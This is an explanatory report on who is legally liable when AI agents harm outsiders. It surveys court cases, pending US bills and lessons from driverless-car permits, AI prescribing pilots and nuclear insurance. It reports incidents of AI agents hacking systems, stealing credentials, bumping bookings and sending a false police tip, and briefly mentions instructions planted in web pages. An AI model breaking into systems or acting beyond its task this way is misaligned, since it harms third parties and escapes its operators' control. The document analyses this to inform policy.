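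In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only supplied the software. The judge held that Workday itself could be liable as the employers' agent, meaning someone who legally acts for another, because the employers had allegedly handed it the job of rejecting candidates. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the supplier of the software was not the one acting. The two decisions are compatible because discrimination law covers an employer's agents, while the CFAA punishes the person who gains access. Who is considered to be acting when software acts therefore depends on which law applies.

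Lawsuits directly about dangerous agents have only just begun. In September, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI was facing a claim over attacks by its agents, and that Anthropic describes liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question. On November 12, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's law against unfair business practices (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, Claims Journal, November 2026). The nonprofits cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

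Unlike plaintiffs using any of the routes above, the nonprofits in that suit are asking the court to stop future development rather than compensate a particular victim, so they don't have to trace an injury to one agent. But they want a judge to halt an industry under a general business statute, and judges usually leave decisions of that size to legislatures.

### Whether existing law is enough

Herbosch thinks existing law can cope with some adjustment, and Schneier would also apply established rules to agents, specifically agency law. He argues that a company that would be bound by its human agent's contracts, or liable for its human writers' mistakes, should still be bound or liable when it uses a machine. This is convincing for the $900 room, since contract law already covers the relationship and only authority and terms remain in dispute.

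The critics are mostly concerned about other victims. If Weil is right about the limits of negligence, a developer could take all the care a court would expect and still cause a disaster, and the victims would recover nothing. The Singapore paper discusses strict liability as a possible response, drawing on *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century English case about people who bring something dangerous onto their land and let it escape. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) sees essential gaps remaining in December 2026, above all for model developers. A developer is often the furthest from the harm, with a deployer's scaffolding and a user's instructions in between.

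Other critics worry about agents that no one is responsible for. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a scheme by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. They borrow from medieval English law, which treated dogs, foxes and wolves differently. A city's chatbot is like a small dog, because it does little harm and has an owner who must put things right. Software that ranks emergency patients is like a dangerous dog, which needs closer control but still has an owner. An open model that thousands of people have copied and altered is like a fox. The wolves are high-risk agents beyond anyone's control, perhaps earning money and creating more agents. Under existing law, there may be no one to sue for the harm they cause.

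The comparison with animals is useful, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, which Farrar compares to a wolf, had a wealthy and identifiable owner. A victim would have a reasonable negligence claim based on the missing safeguards and the staff's response to the June alert. The lack of intent prevents a hacking charge but not a negligence claim. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, likewise reports that lawsuits are possible but criminal cases would face an extremely high burden.

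So when the company can be identified, the law leaves only three gaps: the missing criminal penalty, the financial losses that negligence and product liability don't cover, and the harms that no known precaution would have prevented. Whether these gaps are acceptable depends partly on what else restrains developers. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits, not new rules, to keep AI safe. A government that relies on lawsuits has more reason to close the gaps than one that also inspects and licenses agents.

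The decided cases are too few and too early to settle the dispute. The rulings in *Mobley* and *Amazon v. Perplexity* came before trial and decided only whether a claim could go ahead or was likely to succeed. Judges in a later case may find different facts. *Garcia* ended in a settlement, so no appeals court will review the judge's decision to let product liability claims proceed.

Strong claims may also never reach court. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told CNN that he did not want to sue OpenAI, although he thinks companies should be legally accountable for such mistakes. Two of the organisations that Claude models broke into had not noticed, and would not have known to sue if Anthropic had not disclosed the break-ins. The cases that reach court come from victims who knew that an AI system was involved, knew whose it was and could afford a lawyer. The absence of judgments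 against developers is therefore poor evidence that agents rarely harm outsiders, or that courts would refuse to compensate those harmed.

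## Proposals to change who is liable

Members of Congress have proposed several laws that would change who pays when an AI system causes harm. Four of them take very different approaches, and none has passed.

In 2025, US senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, which would apply product liability to AI systems. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* in June 2025. It would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclose more about their models.

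The other two proposals came after the break-ins of summer 2026. On October 1, Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to the companies behind agents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported that they had introduced the bill, but a day later LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described it as a plan. On October 7, House Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

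| | AI LEAD Act | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act (draft) | RISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Developer; sometimes the deployer | Developer and operator | Developer | The professional who uses the system, not the developer |
| For what | Injury, property damage, financial or reputational loss, severe distress | Hacking by an agent | Harm caused by AI | Errors in professional work |
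| Standard | Carelessness, a broken promise or a dangerous defect | Developer: should have known the agent could hack. Operator: knew it would recklessly do damage | Liable despite reasonable care | Developer immune unless reckless or worse |
| Main defence | Someone else's modification caused all the harm | Reasonable safeguards (developer) | Reasonable care is no defence | Public disclosure |
| Who may act | Individuals and attorneys general | Attorneys general; presumably also victims, as under the present CFAA | Third parties | Clients can still sue the professional |

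### What the victim would have to prove

Suppose again that a travel company's agent, built on another company's model, breaks into a guesthouse's booking system, cancels a stranger's reservation and corrupts records that cost $20,000 to restore. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports a similar case from Australia, where a man asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else from the class.

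Trahan's draft would require the guesthouse to prove the least. Stanciuc reports that the developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care. The guesthouse would still have to show that the agent caused the damage, which could be difficult without the travel company's logs.

The AI LEAD Act would allow four claims against a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, and a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. The last is a form of strict liability, and the victim needs no contract with the developer. The bill counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design, so the developer could not reply that nobody designed the agent to break in. It also covers purely financial loss, which negligence law usually does not cover.

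Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can already, in some cases, infer a defect from the incident itself, without proof of a specific fault. For example, if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may find fault without examining the car's data.

However, the bill's strict liability may be weaker than it looks. A victim who alleges a dangerous design must normally prove that the developer could have reduced the risk with a reasonable alternative. The bill attaches this requirement to the claim for careless design, but describes it in the language used for the strict claim. If a court applied the requirement to both claims, the guesthouse would again have to pay experts to explain how the developer should have trained its model.

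The AI Agent Accountability Act would remove the need to prove that a person intended the break-in. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a news report from Taiwan, a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. After the disclosures of 2026, any leading developer should know that its agents can hack, so most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

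Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley had described the bill as covering "reckless" design. But "should have known" is closer to negligence, which is a low standard for a crime, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. The standard would be easier to defend if the bill applied it only to damages and required recklessness for criminal penalties.

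### Developer or deployer

Under the AI LEAD Act, the travel company would be liable as if it were the developer if it had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Booking hotels is presumably an intended use, so it would not count as misuse. If the company had not substantially modified the system either, the court would have to dismiss it from the case on request, provided the developer was in the case and able to pay.

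But the bill also defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system. A travel company that wrote the scaffolding around the model could therefore count as the developer of the finished agent. The guesthouse could sue both companies, and they could still blame each other.

If the model's developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the deployer is liable in its place and can then try to recover the money from the developer. This is a useful response to judgment-proof developers because it protects victims and gives deployers such as travel companies a reason to choose developers that can pay.

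The AI Agent Accountability Act would make the travel company liable only if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. A company with no warning would not be liable, but one that had ignored an earlier break-in might be. If the developer also had reasonable safeguards, nobody would have to pay the guesthouse under this bill, though Trahan's draft would cover that case.

If only the developer has to pay for damage, the travel company in the earlier example has little reason to spend $500 on a list of approved websites, even though the list could have prevented the break-in. Under the AI LEAD Act, the developer could respond by making such a list part of the system's intended use. A travel company that deliberately ignored this condition could then be liable itself.

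### Who could sue

The guesthouse might not be able to sue under the AI LEAD Act. The section on developers is headed "harm to business or consumer", but the enforcement section lets only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general sue. If a company owns the guesthouse, it could not sue for its $20,000. The traveller who lost the reservation could sue, but might have lost only the difference in price for another room. Excluding companies may be a drafting mistake, but it matters because most known victims of the 2026 break-ins were organisations.

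The strict liability claim also concerns a product's condition "at the time of sale or distribution". OpenAI never sold or distributed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so people whose credentials the agents stole would probably have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

The bill would help those people in other ways. They would have four years to sue from the time they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law. That could compensate earlier victims, but it can't change how carefully anyone acted in the past, and developers could fairly object that they had no chance to plan for it.

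Public enforcement is valuable when victims can't afford a lawyer or don't want to sue. The AI Agent Accountability Act would let federal and state attorneys general prosecute developers and operators. Some states may be willing to act, since more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios.

### Immunity in return for disclosure

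The RISE Act would not change the outcome of the guesthouse's case, because its immunity applies only when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI system to serve a client. Senator Cynthia Lummis's office, in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), denies that this is "blanket immunity" and stresses that professionals would remain responsible for checking the system's output.

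The outcome is less certain if a lawyer's agent breaks into a stranger's computer while looking for evidence for a client. The bill doesn't limit the immunity to claims by clients, so the developer might try to invoke it if the stranger sued. The developer would have to show that the break-in was an "error", which includes a deceptive action that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. Logging in under a false name might qualify. Lummis probably did not intend this result. The developer would still lose its immunity if it had been reckless.

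In exchange, developers would have to publish a good deal:

- a description of the model's training data, test results, intended uses, limitations and safeguards
- the hidden instructions that the model receives, and any guiding document used to train it
- the guidance given to people who rate its answers
- clear documentation for professionals about how the system is known to fail.

Developers could withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to give a written reason. They would have 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. The documents would disclose much more than most agent developers now publish, but a developer that prefers secrecy could decline the offer and remain open to lawsuits.

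The bill had no cosponsors in April 2026, according to AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* still listed it in committee in June. Its planned start date of December 1, 2025, has passed.

### Small companies and open weights

Critics of stricter liability worry most about its effect on small developers and those that publish their models' weights. This worry has some basis in the AI LEAD Act, which would apply to developers of any size, so a student who publishes a model would face the same strict liability as OpenAI.

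It offers a defence when someone else's substantial modification caused all the harm, but only if the developer did not authorise the change and could not reasonably have anticipated it. People often remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so a court could easily decide that the developer should have expected such a change.

The rule that makes deployers liable in place of developers whom courts can't reach could also discourage the use of foreign open models. If a travel company ran Moonshot's Kimi on its own computers and American courts couldn't reach Moonshot, the travel company would take on Moonshot's liability as well as its own. It might still accept that risk for an agent that only reads hotel reviews.

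According to 葉, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that these models strengthen defences and transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks open-weight models are more likely to have the opposite effect. For a small developer that can't get insurance, liability could have the same effect as a ban.

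Small companies that use other companies' models have different interests. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that has written a model bill for strict liability, argues that leading developers use contracts to push responsibility onto small businesses that can't test or fix the models. The AI LEAD Act would make contract clauses that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable. The group also argues that victims face an impossible burden if they must prove carelessness when the developer holds the evidence. Courts can order disclosure and infer fault, so the burden is not impossible, but a guesthouse with a $20,000 loss could rarely afford the process.

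### Liability, rules or both

The Trump administration prefers liability to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, also argues that existing liability laws work better than new rules. One advantage is that officials don't have to know the right precautions for a technology that changes every few months.

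Taken literally, though, Bessent's principle is strict liability, which existing law mostly does not impose. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers if the courts regard AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. But if the administration wants developers to pay for any harm their agents cause, it needs a law closer to Trahan's draft than to current law.

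The administration has also responded to late incident reports. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed the false police tip, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and fix the harm, and warned that delayed notification "will not be tolerated". The warning set no deadline or penalty, so it may not change the fact that companies that fear lawsuits have a reason to delay.

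Hawley wants both liability and regulation. On September 30 he chaired a Senate hearing on attacks by agents, where he said that people who make a product recklessly should answer for the damage, such as a crashed hospital emergency room. He also supports mandatory federal testing, and he and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pushing for a vote on their AI bill that month, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Two other Republicans at the hearing, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, stressed the need to stay ahead of China. Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards and reviews, and Andy Kim argued that voluntary commitments were not enough.

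Senate negotiators were considering a draft bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also override state AI laws, whereas the AI LEAD Act would mostly leave them in place.

The witnesses disagreed more about where to start than about the danger. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told the senators that AI companies could already be held to account in civil cases under consumer protection and state tort law. LaCasse reports that he also proposed letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the CFAA, and imposing strict liability for serious physical injury or death from AI-related cyber incidents. Strict liability would not help the guesthouse, because nobody was hurt.

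Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, put more weight on the period before release. He wants independent researchers to have the same access as a developer's employees while it is building a model. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asked Congress to make developers disclose their incident logs and how much computing power they devote to safety.

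Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, described an AI model that had guided an attacker into a water facility's control network and attempted more than 2,800 credential attacks. Existing law covers such an attacker. The new proposals would matter most if the model's developer had neglected its safeguards, or if no person had intended an attack.

Witnesses at a hearing like this can identify gaps and explain possible remedies, but they can't measure the effects of a new law. OpenAI's Sam Altman declined an invitation that the company says it received only the Friday before, and no other AI developer was represented, so the senators heard little about the costs of liability from the developers who would pay them.

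A bill's text is evidence of who would owe what, at least until a court interprets it, but not of the bill's effects. In its summary of the AI LEAD Act, the Senate Judiciary Committee says liability would give developers an incentive to design and deploy their products safely. That is a reasonable prediction from economic theory, but the summary includes no estimate of how many accidents the bill would prevent or how many useful products it would discourage.

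Supporters of testing and supporters of liability could both get much of what they want. Under the AI LEAD Act, a court in a careless-design claim would have to treat a system that broke an applicable safety regulation as defective with respect to the risks the regulation addressed. Compliance would count in the developer's favour but would not defeat the claim. If Congress also required developers to test whether agents stay out of other people's computers, a developer that skipped the test would be much easier to sue. A developer that passed would still have reason to fix problems the test missed.

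## Evidence from driving, medicine and nuclear power

Other industries have used staged permission and special liability rules for decades, so researchers can study the effects of such rules there before a bill on AI agents passes. Self-driving cars are the closest comparison, because their software acts in public without a person's approval and can injure third parties.

### California's permits for self-driving cars

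A company that wants to run driverless cars commercially in California must first test them with a safety driver who can take over, then test them with nobody at the wheel, and then apply to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for permission to deploy them. Under the current rules, set out in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. It must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicles, software and operations are safe.

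The mileage requirement can catch only gross faults. Human drivers have about four crashes serious enough to report to the police per million miles in the places where the driverless taxi company Waymo operates, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). If crashes are independent, a car with that crash rate has an 82% chance of driving 50,000 miles without one, and a car that crashes five times as often has a 36% chance. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the safety case, which the company itself prepares.

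The rules also give outsiders a way to reach the company. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to send the manufacturer a notice, and Inside Global Tech reports that the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours. Companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. No such channel exists for AI agents. Philadelphia's police learned that a Claude model had sent them a false tip only when Anthropic told them, 81 days after the tip.

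### How the DMV reversed a step

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had permission to run 300 driverless cars in San Francisco. In August 2023 the DMV halved that number after a car struck a fire engine, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023). On October 2 a hit-and-run driver threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which struck and trapped her. She suffered serious injuries. KQED reported that Cruise failed to disclose the full details of the collision.

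Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites unsafe performance and misrepresentation of safety information as grounds. The suspension had no end date, but the DMV told Cruise what it had to do to apply for reinstatement. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the suspension returned it to the first permit stage rather than taking it off the road entirely.

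That response was much narrower than the US government's action against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, after which every user lost access. Under the new rules, the DMV can impose even narrower restrictions by limiting a fleet's size, location or speed, or the weather it drives in. A regulator could similarly withdraw a booking agent's permission to pay but let it continue to search.

The Cruise case also shows how much a regulator relies on a company's honesty. The DMV at least knew that a collision had happened, but a regulator of AI agents may not know about an accident at all, because few accidents involving agents have witnesses.

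### Waymo's crash record

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In September 2026 it completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in California alone (Hubbard, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, published another in July, summarised in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

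| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, up to June 2026 | About 50 million, from 2021 to 2024 |
| Crashes counted | Any reported injury | Those a person would typically report to the police |
| Waymo, per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human drivers, per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |
| Difference in San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |

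IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, so the two analyses nearly agree when they count the same kind of event. The human baseline is less certain than Waymo's own figures because people fail to report many crashes. Waymo adjusts its baseline for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that police records miss. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

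The baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo is therefore safer than average driving in those cities, which is a lower standard than sober, attentive driving. The figures also do not establish that California's permits made Waymo safe. That would require comparing Waymo with a similar company that never needed permits.

The gaps in the data may be more useful than the crash rates to people designing rules for AI agents. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the number of miles they drive. Only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so IIHS could not calculate other companies' crash rates. The raw count of crashes is also misleading, because IIHS judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes were serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police.

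California's new rules require mileage data. The equivalent for agents would be a count of tasks, reported alongside incidents. If a law required only incident reports, the most widely used agents would look the most dangerous.

### Clinical trials and Utah's AI prescriptions

New drugs also reach patients in steps. A phase 1 trial typically gives the drug to fewer than 100 people, mainly to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients. In phase 3, researchers usually assign hundreds or thousands of patients at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. Random assignment makes the two groups similar, so a difference in their health is probably due to the drug. Waymo's comparison with human drivers did not use random assignment.

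Utah has applied a similar sequence to an AI system that prescribes acne treatment. On October 5, 2026, the company Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised a pilot in three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
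2. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case involving a side effect or an escalation.

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

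| | Gate | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars in California | Test miles in each phase, and a safety case | Limits on the fleet, or suspension of the driverless permits |
| New drugs | Evidence of safety, then of benefit over a comparison group | Regulators halt the trial or withdraw approval |
| Nolla's acne prescriptions | Agreement with physicians, no serious harm, state approval | Permission expires after 12 months unless the state extends it |

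Nolla's first gate would stop most poor systems. If physicians agreed with only 90% of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, the AI would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement over 100 patients. The pilot is much less able to detect rare harm. Even if none of 500 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%. That uncertainty would be alarming for a strong heart drug, but Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. This restriction probably protects patients more than the number of reviewed cases does.

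The result can also depend on how the state counts agreement. In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions. Physicians review the first 250 renewals for each class of drug and about 10% of later ones, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. When a physician did not approve a renewal, a second one reviewed it, and in 97% of cases at least one physician approved. Doctronic would therefore meet a 95% standard only if the state counted approval by either physician as agreement.

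Automation bias may also inflate the agreement rate. Nolla could reduce the bias by having the physicians write their own prescriptions before they see the AI's.

People also disagree about who should decide whether a pilot goes ahead. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter complaining that the board had learned late of the agreement for the Doctronic pilot. The board strongly recommended suspending the programme, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce responded the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and the pilot continued. The office that negotiates these pilots is part of that department, so a body with no stake in their success might judge them more strictly.

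Utah has kept liability in place alongside supervision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), states that the permission is not an endorsement. Patients and third parties who suffer physical harm can still pursue any legal remedy that the agreement does not expressly waive.

On November 24, the office posted a draft law that would set general rules for clinical AI. It distinguishes systems that act only after a clinician's decision, systems that act first under an approved protocol, and systems that diagnose or prescribe without meaningful review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that meaningful review would require a licensed provider to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches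 the patient. This is stricter than requiring a human in the loop, and approving prescriptions in batches would presumably not qualify. The draft would also preserve malpractice claims.

### Whether liability slows innovation

Opponents of strict liability predict that it will discourage useful products. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have tested this prediction on medical devices.

After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt in 1990, injured patients sued the large companies that had supplied its materials. In their first study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Galasso and Luo treat the sudden rise in suppliers' liability risk as a natural experiment. They use a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group. For example, if implant patents had fallen by 20% while patents for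 comparable devices rose by 10%, they would attribute the 30-percentage-point gap to the lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo found a large fall in implant innovation, but no significant change in the suppliers' own patents on polymers, the plastics used in implants. The damage to innovation therefore appeared among the suppliers' customers, the implant makers. A supplier can protect itself by refusing to sell to them, which leaves them without the materials they need.

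A model's developer is a supplier, like a company that sells plastic for medical implants. If a developer had to pay for every accident involving its customers' agents, it might refuse to serve hospitals or small companies without insurance. But a developer can train its model to resist planted instructions, while a plastics company could do little to make a jaw implant safer. Developers also want to sell agents, so they would lose more by leaving the market. The comparison fits publishers of open-weight models better, because they can't control how people use a model and may earn nothing from it. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from most lawsuits over implants and left the implant makers liable, which is a more precise remedy than weakening liability for everyone.

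The results of the second study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), differ somewhat from those of the first. The study combines records of lawsuits and new products for leading medical device companies. Both the companies being sued and others selling the same category of device became less likely to introduce new products. The decline did not spread to other categories, and the companies' patenting did not slow. Lawsuits seem to have affected what companies brought to market more than how much they invented.

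This is weaker evidence that liability was the cause. Lawsuits often follow a device's failure, and the failure alone could make doctors and patients avoid the whole category. The rise in suppliers' risk is a better test, because it did not begin with a problem in the suppliers' own research.

Both studies measure innovation but not injuries, so neither result settles whether liability is worthwhile. Some of the missing devices might have helped patients, and others might have harmed them. A legislature applying the findings to agents would need to know whether the products that disappear are helpful or harmful ones.

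### Insurance for nuclear accidents

A serious nuclear accident could cost more than the plant's owner is able to pay, which is the judgment-proof problem on a very large scale. Congress addressed it in 1957 with the Price–Anderson Act, and in 2024 extended the system for another 40 years, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2024). The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes how it pays for harm to the public:

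- Each plant must have $500 million of private insurance.
- If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors contribute equally, up to $158 million per reactor. A surcharge can raise this to $165.9 million.
- The industry's liability ends there, at a total of about $16.3 billion.

Suppose a nuclear accident does $40 billion of damage. Insurance pays $0.5 billion and reactor owners pay about $15.8 billion, which leaves about $23.7 billion. Congress must then "thoroughly review" the accident and take the action necessary for full compensation, according to *Senate Report 109-99*. Victims would have to wait for legislators to decide how much to pay and where the money should come from.

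The Congressional Research Service (2018) reports that critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy that distorts energy markets. Supporters reply that the system guarantees a source of compensation that ordinary lawsuits might not provide, or might provide more slowly. Both claims can be true, because the pool can help victims even though they or taxpayers bear the risk above the cap.

The size of the subsidy depends on how likely the $40 billion accident is, which nobody knows well. If each reactor has a one-in-100,000 chance of such an accident per year, the uncovered damage has an expected cost of $237,000 per reactor per year. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected cost is about $2.4 million, more than twice the $1.1 million average yearly premium that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports for a single-reactor site.

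AI developers could form a similar pool, which would give each a reason to care about the others' safety. To match the nuclear fund, the six companies that signed the September accord would each have to pledge about $2.6 billion on top of $500 million of insurance. But with equal shares, a company that caused an accident would pay no more into the pool than its careful competitors. The nuclear industry can tolerate this partly because reactors need licences and inspectors check them. A pool for AI would need comparable supervision, or contributions that rise with risk.

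Membership would also be harder to enforce, because anyone can run a copy of an open-weight model, whereas a nuclear regulator knows where every reactor is.

The argument for a liability cap is weaker for AI than for nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that the cap helped encourage private investment in commercial nuclear power, but AI developers have attracted enormous investment without one. Congress could require the insurance and the pool without the cap.

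### What carries over to AI agents

Staged permission works best when someone can define the job, count how often the system does it and recognise a failure. Driving, prescribing and booking hotels meet those conditions. A general-purpose agent that both books hotels and edits a company's accounts does not, because a good record at one job is little evidence of how well it does the other. Utah avoids this problem by authorising acne treatment rather than the underlying model. A regulator of agents could likewise grant permission for a particular job with particular tools.

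The speed at which agents can be deployed is a bigger obstacle. Waymo took 11 years to go from its first project to a public driverless service, and each additional car costs money and needs a road. A developer can offer a new agent to millions of people on the day it is ready. A time-based gate, such as Nolla's minimum of four weeks in the first stage, would therefore do little to control a release unless the regulator also limited the number of users or tasks.

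A related difficulty is that software is updated, whereas a drug's chemical composition stays the same after its trial. Waymo checks each software release before using it, but its 271 million miles combine the results of many releases. Travel companies would have less time to build up a record. At 2,000 bookings a month, a company would take three months to handle the 6,000 bookings it needs to be fairly sure of seeing an error that occurs once in 2,000 bookings. By then, the developer may have replaced the model.

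AI agents also face deliberate attacks, which make past results a less reliable guide to future harm. Criminals who plant instructions in web pages look for whatever the last test missed, whereas a skin condition doesn't change in order to defeat a treatment, and most drivers don't try to make a Waymo car crash.

Agents are easier to test than drugs in one respect. A travel company can send a random 5% of its bookings to a new version of its agent, keep the old version for the rest, and compare the errors and refunds. It can repeat this with every update, and return all bookings to the old version within minutes if the new one does worse. The comparison would miss harm to outsiders unless the company gave them a way to report it.
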